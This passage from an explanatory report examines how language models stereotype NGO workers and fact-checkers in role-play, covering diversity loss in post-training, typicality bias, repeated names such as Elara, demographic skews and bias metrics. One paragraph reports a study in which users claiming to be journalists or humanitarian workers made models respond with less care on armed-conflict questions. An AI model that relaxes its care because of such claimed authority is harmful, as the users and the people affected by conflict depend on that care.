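Asking for an NGO worker made every model's replies longer, although they were already at least twice as long as those of real NGO workers. It also tended to make them harder to read. By a standard readability formula, the real replies suit a reader at about a US ninth-grade level, while the models' replies mostly required a college education. The role therefore made the text less like that of real NGO workers in length and readability. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the real workers produced their replies with the help of software and nobody told the models to be brief.

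The effect on tone is less clear because the two programs used to measure it gave conflicting results. In the first program's ratings, the NGO role cut the share of very positive replies from 33% to 12% for GPT-4o mini and from 29% to 6% for Llama. In the second's, almost all of these two models' replies were positive with or without the role, compared with only a third of the real workers' replies. The results may differ because a reply condemning hatred contains many negative words but has a kind message, and the two programs weigh these differently. Finding out whether a model's NGO workers sound grim or hopeful therefore requires reading some of the replies.

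The study also lacks a comparison with another profession. A teacher or an accountant might have written just as much, in which case the extra length would not be specific to NGO workers.

### Pictures of fact-checkers, and how much direct evidence exists

For fact-checkers, the nearest thing to a direct test used images. *What Does a Journalist Look like?* examined 84 pictures that the image generator Midjourney made from seven words and phrases, including "fact-checker". The first four pictures for that prompt, from August 2022, contained almost no people. One resembled a display for marking claims true or false, and another resembled a chart of hundreds of small boxes. In February 2023, a newer version drew people for the same prompt, including two boys who appeared to have bruised or bloodied faces.

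A stern face in one of these pictures would prove little about fact-checkers, because only three of the more than 60 people in the whole set were smiling. The set also included reporters, correspondents and news commentators. Midjourney has changed a great deal since then, and a picture cannot show how a character talks.

Researchers test models with collections of ready-made personas, some of which are relevant here. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) includes an "NGO Director" who manages programmes, fundraising and donor relations, a description almost entirely about the job. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) lists a maternal health advocate and a small-town journalist who writes "glowing reviews" of an actor. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a single mother who relies on a mobile clinic and "is grateful for the organizer's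 efforts". The organizer is the sort of person an NGO might employ, and the persona includes the patient's gratitude before the model writes any story.

Some prompts explicitly ask for a typical portrayal of a role. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of how well models can anticipate public comments on proposed US regulations, has them write as one of seven kinds of stakeholder, including an advocacy group. The instructions ask for the stakeholder's "typical concerns, vocabulary, and framings", so a model that writes clichéd comments is following instructions. Such prompts show how people and models describe these roles, but they do not measure what a job title alone changes.

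The direct evidence consists of two studies of text and one of images. Kunkel and colleagues had three models answer a questionnaire as someone at an environmental NGO, and Ngueajio and colleagues had three models write short replies as NGO workers. The Midjourney study used "fact-checker" as an image prompt. No published study appears to have compared text that a language model wrote as a fact-checker with a baseline, or compared the two jobs with each other.

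### When a title matters, and when it hardly does

Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) found that assigning a model a role had little or no effect on how it portrayed Palestinians and Israelis. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, they gave five models the role of a journalist, UN peacekeeper, traveller, local resident or world leader, and had them fill in the gaps in a short description of a Palestinian or an Israeli whom the narrator had recently met. Across 3,200 replies, models in the peacekeeper role used somewhat more words for tiredness, but the choice of model mattered more than the choice of role. Mentioning the war in Gaza changed the descriptions considerably, especially those of Palestinians.

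The task probably explains much of this, because the narrator was describing somebody else and the gaps allowed for little more than an age, a home, an occupation and an adjective or two. A diary leaves far more room for stereotypes about the narrator.

Models can also react to the same title in opposite ways. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged a fictional "Person X" in scenarios involving a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. Human participants in an earlier study had judged the three versions nearly alike. Both models gave significantly different judgements for every pair of jobs, but Claude was harshest in the butcher version and most lenient in the firefighter version, where GPT-4o was harshest. The differences may look larger than they are, because one model's repeated answers probably vary less than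 the answers of many different people, but a result from one model is still a poor guide to another.

The title can also come from the user. Someone who writes "I am an NGO worker, please draft a story for our newsletter" gives the model a job title without asking it to play a role. Kunkel and colleagues tested both forms. GPT-5.2 moved less when the user claimed the role than when the prompt assigned it (0.74 points against 1.28), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved more (1.93 against 1.68). *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) similarly found that models' ratings of how wrong an act is depended on the role the conversation implied for the user.

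A job title in the prompt can affect more than the style of the response. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested whether models respond with enough care to questions about armed conflicts. When users presented themselves as journalists, humanitarian workers or other professionals, GPT-4o mini failed in 53% of scenarios, Grok 4 in 40% and Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning on, in 20%. The researchers conclude that claiming professional authority makes models more compliant.

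Some evidence suggests that models also process stereotypes differently from material that contradicts them. In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Messi Lee and Calvin Lai tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models sorted words under pairings that either matched a common association or went against it, and their steps generally took more tokens when the pairing went against it. By analogy, a model might need fewer tokens for a humourless fact-checker than for a funny one, though the study did not test this.

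*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduces bias only selectively, so longer reasoning can't be assumed to remove stereotypes. In its test, a model assigns each word on a list to one of two groups. The score is the share of words that follow the stereotype in one category, plus the same share in the other category, minus 1. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. In an invented example, a model that assigns 8 of 10 warm words to NGO workers and 7 of 10 cold words to fact-checkers scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. The section "Why models return to the same character" covers why training produces such associations.

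### A small test to run at home

Anyone with access to a chatbot can compare the two jobs directly by testing prompts with four roles: an NGO worker, a fact-checker, an accountant and a "person". The "person" prompt provides the baseline text, and the accountant prompt shows how a model responds to an ordinary job title, a comparison missing from the hate-speech study.

Two questions, both made up for this report, are enough to show what a job title changes. The first is "You are an NGO worker. In about 80 words, describe how you spent last Saturday," which can be repeated with "a fact-checker" as the job. Saturday is a day off, so the job should have little effect on the answer. If the NGO worker spends every Saturday at a shelter and the fact-checker spends hers correcting a menu, the model has extended the job to the character's whole life. The second question has the same opening sentence,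 followed by "A neighbour tells you that the town's water is unsafe. In about 80 words, describe what you do next." Here both jobs give the character something useful to do, and the reader can see what the model adds beyond that.

Fifty replies for each role and question make 400. The test needs this many partly because models don't always play a role the same way. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that models had the most trouble expressing occupation and political stance consistently. If a feature appears in about half the replies, a gap of less than 20 percentage points between two roles could easily be chance with 50 replies per role. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes 200 replies per role. For comparison, Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 replies for each of their roles and another 1,200 from the models' default assistant.

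Everything except the role has to stay the same:

- the model and its exact version, with all the replies collected within a few days;
- the language, the requested length and the rest of the wording. It is a good idea to use five wordings of the opening sentence, with ten replies to each, as long as every role gets the same five;
- the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Kunkel and colleagues set it to zero, which suits a questionnaire, but here it would produce nearly the same story 50 times. The normal setting is better;
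- the context. Each reply needs a new conversation, with memory and custom instructions switched off, so that the model knows nothing about the user's own job.

Researchers should choose which features to count before they read the replies. These might include whether the character makes a joke, comforts somebody, corrects somebody, wears glasses or works on a day off. Someone who searches through hundreds of features afterwards will find a few that differ by chance. It also helps to shuffle the replies and hide the job titles before counting, although the text will sometimes reveal the job. "Which words and traits mark a role" describes how to compare the vocabulary.

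Some replies may not take on the role. Lu and colleagues found, for instance, that models told to be a lawyer often answered as an AI with legal knowledge, because that role is close to their usual one. Evaluators, reviewers and examiners are also close to it, so a fact-checker may well be too. These replies need to be counted separately, or the fact-checker may seem to have no personality when the model was speaking as itself.

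| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The NGO worker comforts people far more often than the other three | The model links this behaviour to NGO work |
| The fact-checker and the accountant are both humourless, and the other two are not | The model links humourlessness to careful desk work in general |
| All three workers differ from the "person" in the same way | Any job title has this effect |
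| A trait appears for the water question but not for Saturday | It may be job content, or the water question may simply invite it |
| All four roles sound alike | The title changes little here, or the question leaves too little room |

The whole test is worth repeating with a model from another company, because Claude and GPT-4o gave different results even for butchers and firefighters.

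## Why models return to the same character

Real fact-checkers vary, and so do the documents that mention them, so a model trained on those documents could in principle write a different fact-checker each time. Developers train a model in several stages before releasing it, and much of this variety can disappear during those stages.

### From varied text to one likely character

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns which words tend to occur together by predicting the text of documents. If fact-checkers often frown in those documents, "frown" becomes more probable after "fact-checker".

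Researchers can check this in the OLMo models, because their developer publishes the training data. For *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. The *base model*, which has only been pretrained, produced a similar pattern in its own text, with slightly fewer women than in the data.

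A base model's writing still varies a lot. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used four versions of a larger OLMo model, one from each stage of training, to continue short stories from the *New Yorker*. From story to story, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human writers' did. After the later stages of training, the model's style varied only about half as much as the human writers' did.

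Those later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. They then use *preference training*, in which people or other models compare answers to the same request and the model learns to give the preferred kind more often. Many developers also train the model on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics.

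In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety each post-training stage removed from three versions of OLMo 3. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Checkable tasks | Variety left |
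|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Preference training is therefore not the only cause. The Think version learned from the written reasoning of just two other models and lost most of its variety while imitating them. The Instruct version learned from a broader set of examples and lost more at the preference stage. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built Instruct on top of the fine-tuned Think model. Not every model loses variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human text they should match.

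Think and Instruct also give users better stories than the base model does, though the stories are much more alike. In the creative writing task, another model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

The last step is sampling, the random choice of each token. If one option has nearly all the probability, sampling picks it almost every time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases, the same displacement that occurs with names.

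A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but not always enough to vary the output. Jang and colleagues asked a model for a 70/30 split between two answers, and in some tests its first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second. Producing the requested split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2. Yet when they asked the same model to describe the split in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Verbalized sampling, a remedy covered in "Prompts that reduce stereotyped portrayals", uses this ability.

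Writing a story probably makes the problem worse. The model generates each word based on the words before it, so one stereotyped choice can lead to several more. For example, once the fact-checker is called Sarah Chen and has adjusted her glasses, a dry remark fits better than a joke.

### A slight preference for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that part of the loss of variety comes from the people who rate the answers, who tend to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They call this *typicality bias*. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after seeing them often and tend to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful.

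To test the idea, the researchers used a public collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model assigned to it. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. When the difference in typicality between an answer and its pair rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model.

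This is good evidence that typical answers win more often, but the reason is less certain. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and the typical one may be clearer or better organised. The pairs also did not test fiction. In a further test on four collections of preferences, base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one about 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One of those collections contained ratings by GPT-4, so not all the preferences came from people.

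*Verbalized Sampling* also shows mathematically how such a preference can grow during training. Suppose that the model gives an answer y the probability p(y) before preference training, and that raters reward both quality and typicality:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α · log p(y)

Here α is the strength of the typicality bias. Training increases the reward but also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, and β is the strength of that penalty. The best solution multiplies each old probability by exp(reward(y) / β). The typicality part of the reward contributes a factor of p(y) to the power α/β, so the new probability q(y) is proportional to

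p(y)^γ · exp(quality(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If there is no typicality bias, γ is 1 and only quality changes the probabilities. Any typicality bias raises γ above 1, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely. When several answers are equally good, as is often true of characters in a story, their relative probabilities depend only on how typical they are.

Suppose a model can write three equally good fact-checkers: a humourless one (50% probability), a funny one (30%) and a nervous one (20%). With a small bias α of 0.1 and a β of 0.1, γ is 2, so we square each probability to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divide each by their sum, 0.38. If β is 0.025, the same bias gives a γ of 5.

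| | Before training | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humourless | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Funny | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Nervous | 20% | 11% | 1% |
| Chance that two stories have the same type | 38% | 50% | 85% |

Humourless fact-checkers were half of the characters and are now nearly all of them, although no rater asked for this. How far this happens in a real model depends on β and on how close training gets to the ideal solution. The study's measured values of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't go directly into the formula because they relate to the average probability per token, not the probability of a whole answer.

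Among equally good answers, the formula makes the most common one more dominant, but a rarer answer can never overtake a more common one.

### Elias in the lighthouse

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked each of four models for a story 5,000 times, using five plain requests such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the location "lighthouse", and seven occupations, among them keeper, clockmaker and librarian. More than half included a lighthouse.

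The researchers then looked for these words in human writing and in OLMo's training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Text | Elias | Elara | Lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 novels published 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo's pretraining data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Stories in OLMo's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
| Stories written by OLMo | 893 | 6,626 | 1,959 |
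| Stories written by all four models | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |

"Elias" appears about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in the novels. Gemini contributes most to that average, using the name about twelve times as often as OLMo. Of the three most distinctive names, Mara is the most common in GPT-5.4-Mini's stories and Elara in OLMo's. Claude rarely uses any of the three but writes about lighthouses more than the other models do.

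For OLMo, the only one of the four models with open training data, the fairest comparison is between the stories it writes and the stories it trained on. "Elara" is far more common in the post-training stories than in the pretraining fiction, so post-training is a plausible source of the name. But OLMo uses the name about 60 times as often as the post-training stories do. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%, contain any of the 11 words. That share rises from 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage. Many of the stories without these words are fan fiction, and some contain adult material or crude humour.

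Typicality bias alone does not easily explain why models keep using the name Elara, since the formula cannot give a rare name a higher score than a common one of equal merit. Perhaps raters preferred the lighthouse stories for other reasons, or fine-tuning had made the name probable before preference training began. The base model may also have already favoured Elara when asked for a story, however rare the name is elsewhere. Hamilton and Mimno did not sample stories from the base model, so their results don't settle this.

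The researchers suggest that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave gentle stories about lighthouse keepers as the safest choice. They present this as a question for future work. The closed models may have learned the pattern from similar preference data, but this is also conjecture because their developers don't publish that data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes the study as an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents, which goes too far. The researchers found stories that could have taught OLMo the pattern, but nobody has retrained OLMo without them to see whether the name Elara disappears.

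The study does show that a model can repeat something far more often than it occurs in any of the training text examined. So when a model keeps writing the same self-sacrificing aid worker, we can't conclude that most writing about aid workers is like that. Part of the cause could be a small number of post-training examples, or the way training rewarded them. The comparison is limited, though, because people do associate charities with warmth and aid work with heroism, while hardly anyone associates stories with Elias. A stereotyped aid worker could come from society, from post-training or from both.

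### Reflection or amplification

A simpler explanation is that models repeat the stereotypes people already hold, and there is good evidence of this for gender. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. They ranked the occupations by each model's share of male characters and compared this ranking with two others, one based on US employment figures and one on people's ratings of how male each job seems. All ten models' rankings were closer to the one based on people's ratings, though the difference was often small and the ratings date from 2003.

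Reflection alone cannot explain the same stories, because they contained far more women than either the workforce or people's beliefs would predict. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the occupations, while at least 80% were men in only 5. Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused this, and point out that men were 82% of the protagonists in stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model that had no post-training. That comparison is weak because GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training data.

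Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, made a better comparison by following one model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training. They collected 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state anyone's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after the final stage. If half of the base model's characters in a job were women, a 3.14-fold increase in the odds would raise their share to about 76%. Yet carpenters and mechanics were the least likely to be women at every stage.

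Post-training thus changed the overall level but mostly kept the stereotyped order of the jobs. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar result for expertise scores, which instruction tuning generally raised without much changing the relative order of demographic groups.

The cause of the shift towards women is still unclear. In OLMo's fine-tuning examples, female words were only 7.7% more frequent than male ones, and mentions of the 15 jobs were mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither explains the shift. As with Elara, word counts in the examples did not predict what the model wrote.

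The idea that models reflect society is least convincing for names. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) tracked two characters, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, across successive versions of Claude. The share of responses with both names fell from 23% to zero by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Society's ideas about people called Elena did not change that much between releases, so the developer's training is a more likely cause of the drop.

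To find out where the humourless fact-checker comes from, researchers would need to change one part of training at a time. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment described as having "90% survival" to one described as having "10% mortality". They fine-tuned two base models, in separate runs, on their own and each other's instruction data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data, which points to pretraining as the main source. The experiment did not test fictional characters or include preference training, but the same design would work for stereotypes about an occupation.

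| Test | Expected if the stereotype comes from pretraining | Expected if it comes from post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write stories with the base model and after each later stage | Most fact-checkers are humourless from the start | They become humourless at a particular stage |
| Swap the post-training data of two base models | The character stays with the base model | The character follows the data |
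| Remove stories about fact-checkers from the post-training data and train again | Little changes | The stereotype weakens |

A mixed result is quite likely. In the invented example, 50% of the base model's fact-checkers were humourless, compared with 92% of the finished model's. That pattern would mean the stereotype came from pretraining and post-training amplified it.

In the first test, some of the difference between the base model and the finished model may come from the wording of the prompts. A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so researchers usually give it the opening of a story and give the finished model a request. Giving every version the same opening sentence to continue would avoid this.

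## Who the model imagines in the job

Most characters get a name before they do anything, and the name usually indicates their gender and sometimes suggests their ethnicity. As with other traits, you can detect a pattern in these details only by counting them across many texts.

Counting matters because people often overlook a stereotype they share. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, asked 500 US adults which of two biased patterns in AI agents' decisions more urgently needed review. In one pattern, agents with female identities were more likely than those with male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another thought it was realistic. Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results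 for Occupations*, found that people rate image search results for a job higher when the pictures match the job's stereotype. Someone who expects aid workers to be women could read twenty stories without noticing that every aid worker in them is a woman.

### Labelling the characters

The easiest method is to ask the model for a profile with separate fields for name, gender and ethnicity. But the model then has to choose an ethnicity, which a story might never mention. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested six models with and without a request for gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Without the request, they could compare only gender across all six models.

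If the characters come from stories, a second model can label their gender. Gadhia and colleagues checked their labelling model on 9,600 stories whose prompts had stated the character's gender. It gave the stated gender for 90.5% of them, the other gender for 5.5% and no gender for 4.0%. With errors of this size, a batch in which 95% of the characters are women is hard to tell from one in which all of them are. Counting "he" and "she" would have worked less well, because 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and had no such pronouns. This problem would be worse with prompts such as "You are a fact-checker", which ask for a first-person voice.

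Ethnicity is harder, since often the only clue is a name. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, chose names with the help of an index computed from New York City baby names:

index = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of White, Hispanic, Black and Asian babies among those with the name)

This is the chance that two randomly chosen babies with the name belong to different groups. An invented name whose bearers are 90% Hispanic, 5% White, 3% Black and 2% Asian scores about 0.19, while a name shared equally by the four groups scores 0.75. A name with a low score is a strong clue to ethnicity, but it may also be a clue to other things. When Wang and colleagues used the five most distinctively White names for each gender and for the population as a whole, four models made between 72% and 82% of the characters Jewish. When the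 prompt said "White" instead of giving a name, GPT-4o mini made none of the characters Jewish. The list probably included many names common in New York's Jewish communities.

### Gap, concentration, shift and slope

Suppose a model writes 100 profiles of aid workers, 90 of them women, and 45% of real aid workers are women (both figures are invented). The simplest measure is the *percentage-point gap*, here 90 − 45 = +45. But positive and negative gaps cancel out when averaged across jobs. If a model makes everyone a man in a job that is 30% female and everyone a woman in a job that is 70% female, the gaps of −30 and +30 average to zero.

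The *share of the most common category*, here 90%, shows how concentrated the output is. *Entropy* measures the same thing using all the categories:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of each category. With two categories, entropy runs from 0 bits, when everyone is the same, to 1 bit for an even split. For the 90 women and 10 men, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. A 55/45 split has an entropy of 0.99 bits, so the generated aid workers vary much less than the real ones. Entropy ignores which group is larger, and 90 men and 10 women would also score 0.47. It therefore needs the gap beside it.

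None of these measures distinguishes a model that adds women to every job from one that exaggerates existing differences between jobs. Kay and colleagues found both kinds of distortion in image search results, which underrepresented women overall and exaggerated existing skews. To separate the two, researchers fit a line through many occupations. The *intercept* is the shift common to all of them. A *slope* of 1 preserves the differences between them, a higher slope exaggerates them, and a lower one narrows them.

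In a job that is 70% female, the odds that a worker is a woman are 70 to 30, or 2.33. With a slope of 2 centred on 50%, the model squares those odds to 5.44, which makes the job 84.5% female. The table compares this with a shift that doubles the odds of a woman in every job.

| Real share of women | Slope of 2 | Shift that doubles the odds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.5% | 46.2% | 26.9% |
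| 50% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 82.4% | 91.6% |

In the last row, the slope and the shift give nearly the same result. Someone who tests only NGO workers therefore cannot tell whether the model exaggerates a stereotype about that job or writes more women into every occupation. Telling the two apart requires testing other occupations, including some that men dominate.

### 41 occupations, four models

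Van der Linden and colleagues applied these measures to their profiles of US workers. They sent each model the instruction "Generate a profile for:" followed by an occupation and "in the United States", and asked for a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000. Each request started a new conversation so that a model could not vary a profile to offset earlier ones. The instruction did not mention diversity. The researchers compared the results with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

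| | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Mistral-medium | Real workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gender, median share | 99% | 89% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Gender entropy, mean | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Most common ethnic group, median share | 79% | 62% | 97% | 86% | – |
| Ethnic entropy, mean | 0.62 to 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.62 to 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.83 | about 1.3 |

In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. Real jobs are also quite segregated, with a gender entropy of 0.66, or a split of about 83 to 17. Mistral's entropy of 0.15 corresponds to a split of about 98 to 2.

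In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the models reversed the workforce's gender majority, 20 times by making most of the workers women. Women are 23% of American chefs, but every model made most of its chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers and 78% of its engineers women, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. Men were most overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

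The next table gives the average gap over all 41 occupations, then the two regression results. The shift is the gap at the occupation where the group's real share is the median. The last column shows how far the slope is from 1.

| Group | Average gap, points | Shift at the median job, points | Slope minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
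| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |
| Women | Slightly positive | −6.1 | +0.17 |

The clearest result is for Black workers. All four models underrepresented them by about 11 points at the median job, which left almost none in many occupations. The slope was below 1 because the models generated too few Black workers for their share to vary much between jobs. The exceptions were a few roles, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's output.

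The averages for Hispanic and Asian workers hide extreme cases. All four models overrepresented Hispanic housekeepers by about 48 percentage points, and 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic, although it was the most varied model overall. Mistral overrepresented Asian biologists by 87 points, and DeepSeek overrepresented Asian librarians by 82. Yet at the median job, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek all slightly underrepresented Asian workers, because they concentrated Asian characters in certain professions and left them out of most others.

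Part of the gap for White workers comes from the labels. The labour statistics count ethnicity and race separately, so a worker can be both Hispanic and White, but the models gave fewer than 1% of their characters more than one label. If 75 of 100 real workers are White and 20 of those are also Hispanic, a model that reproduced all 100 but labelled those 20 only "Hispanic" would appear to have 55 White workers, 20 too few. The statistics imply that about a third of cooks have overlapping labels, so this effect could explain a large part of the 31-point gap.

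The pooled estimate of the shift for women is negative, but when the researchers analysed the models separately, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral had 7 to 11 points too many women at the median job. Only Gemini had too few, by 7.6 points, and that result depends on the method. The main analysis gives less weight to unusual occupations, which may include those where Gemini reversed the majority. With the coefficients from an ordinary regression, Gemini had about 1 point too many women.

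The exaggeration is easier to trust because all four models show the same S-shaped curve. According to the pooled coefficients, a job that is 20% female in reality is about 5% female in the models' output, one that is 50% female is 73% female, and one that is 70% female is 97% female. This curve is much steeper than the constructed example with a slope of 2. The slopes in the two tables are on different scales because van der Linden and colleagues use the real share in their regression, while the example uses its odds.

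They conclude that the similar patterns in models from the United States, China and France point to shared causes, such as similar training data. That is plausible, but they used only one prompt, and its wording might have affected all four models in the same way.

### Starting from the person

Wang and colleagues instead specified a person and let the model choose the job. They asked four models for a 200-word description of someone, including the person's occupation. Some prompts stated an ethnicity, as in "a Hispanic man", and others gave only a name, such as Juan. GPT-4o mini often chose "community organizer", a job similar to campaigning for an NGO. The table shows how often it did so in 50 descriptions per group.

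| Group | Ethnicity stated | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 64% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 48% | 20% |
| Asian | 0% | 18% |
| White | 0% | 16% |

The study's text also quotes 64% and 48% when discussing the results for names, but its tables show that those figures come from prompts that stated the ethnicity. With names alone, the association nearly disappears. The difference between 26% and 16% is only five characters (13 and 8), and another 8% of the characters with White names were simply "organizers".

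When the prompt stated an ethnicity, GPT-4o mini made 92% of Asian characters software engineers and gave White characters jobs such as software engineer, marketing manager and teacher. It never made a character from either group a community organizer. Llama 3.1 70B made 74% of both Black and Hispanic characters teachers, and Command R+ tended to make characters lawyers. The GPT-4o mini result doesn't prove that the model would make most community organizers Black if the prompt gave only the job. In van der Linden and colleagues' test, which gave only the job, models made very few of the workers Black in most jobs.

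A February 2026 audit specified neither the person nor the job. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, had nine OpenAI models and three Mistral models "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" at a time, until they had 10,000 from each. They then measured how strongly each part of an identity was associated with occupation, education, social class and interests, using a statistic called *Cramér's V*:

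V = √(χ² / (n · m))

Here n is the number of profiles, χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the two features were unrelated, and m is one less than the number of categories in the feature with fewer categories. V ranges from 0 when the features are unrelated to 1 when the association is as strong as possible. If 90 of 100 NGO workers in an invented batch are women but only 50 of 100 fact-checkers are, χ² is 38.1 and V is √(38.1 / 200) = 0.44.

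Cao and colleagues rescaled V so that a score above 1 counts as very high bias. On that scale, the association with occupation averaged 1.20 for names, 1.09 for ethnicity and 0.98 for gender. Newer models were not consistently less biased. Averaged over all 16 pairs of features, the score fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5.

These scores measure how strongly a model links identity to work, not whether the link is a stereotype. A model that reversed the stereotypes, making every engineer a woman and every nurse a man, would still score very high. Real workforces would score above 0 too, and the audit did not compare its results with labour statistics. The high score for names may be partly an artefact, because V tends to be too high when many categories, such as rare names, contain few profiles.

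### No baseline for NGO workers or fact-checkers

For NGO workers and fact-checkers, even the percentage-point gap is hard to calculate, because US labour statistics have no separate category for either job. The statistics classify people by what they do, not by who employs them, so an NGO's accountant counts as an accountant.

Fact-checking is a distinct activity, but it probably has too few workers for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which does not publish percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) tested the image generator Midjourney on 67 occupations and lists 11 that Midjourney drew as women. Three of those (model, florist and cheerleader) have no published figure for this reason.

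Researchers can use a broader or neighbouring category instead. For example, Gadhia and colleagues compared "scientist" with all life, physical and social science occupations. Researchers could compare fact-checkers with newscasters, 41.1% of whom were women in 2025, but reading the news on air is a different job and may attract different people.

A US benchmark would be a poor fit, since about nine in ten humanitarian workers are nationals of the country they work in. The four ethnic groups in van der Linden and colleagues' study would put a Kenyan nurse and a Nigerian driver in the same category, although in a story set in Nairobi one is local and the other foreign. It would be more useful to label whether the character comes from the country where the story takes place.

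An exact baseline is not always necessary. If 90 of 100 generated fact-checkers are women, chance alone could move that share by about 6 points either way. Even so, it is far above an even split and women's share of newscasters (41.1%) or all US workers (47.1%). The missing baseline matters more when 60% of a batch are women, because that share might be accurate or well off. Comparing the results with those for other jobs and for a "person" can then show whether the title changed anything, but not what the share should be.

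### Whether to match the workforce

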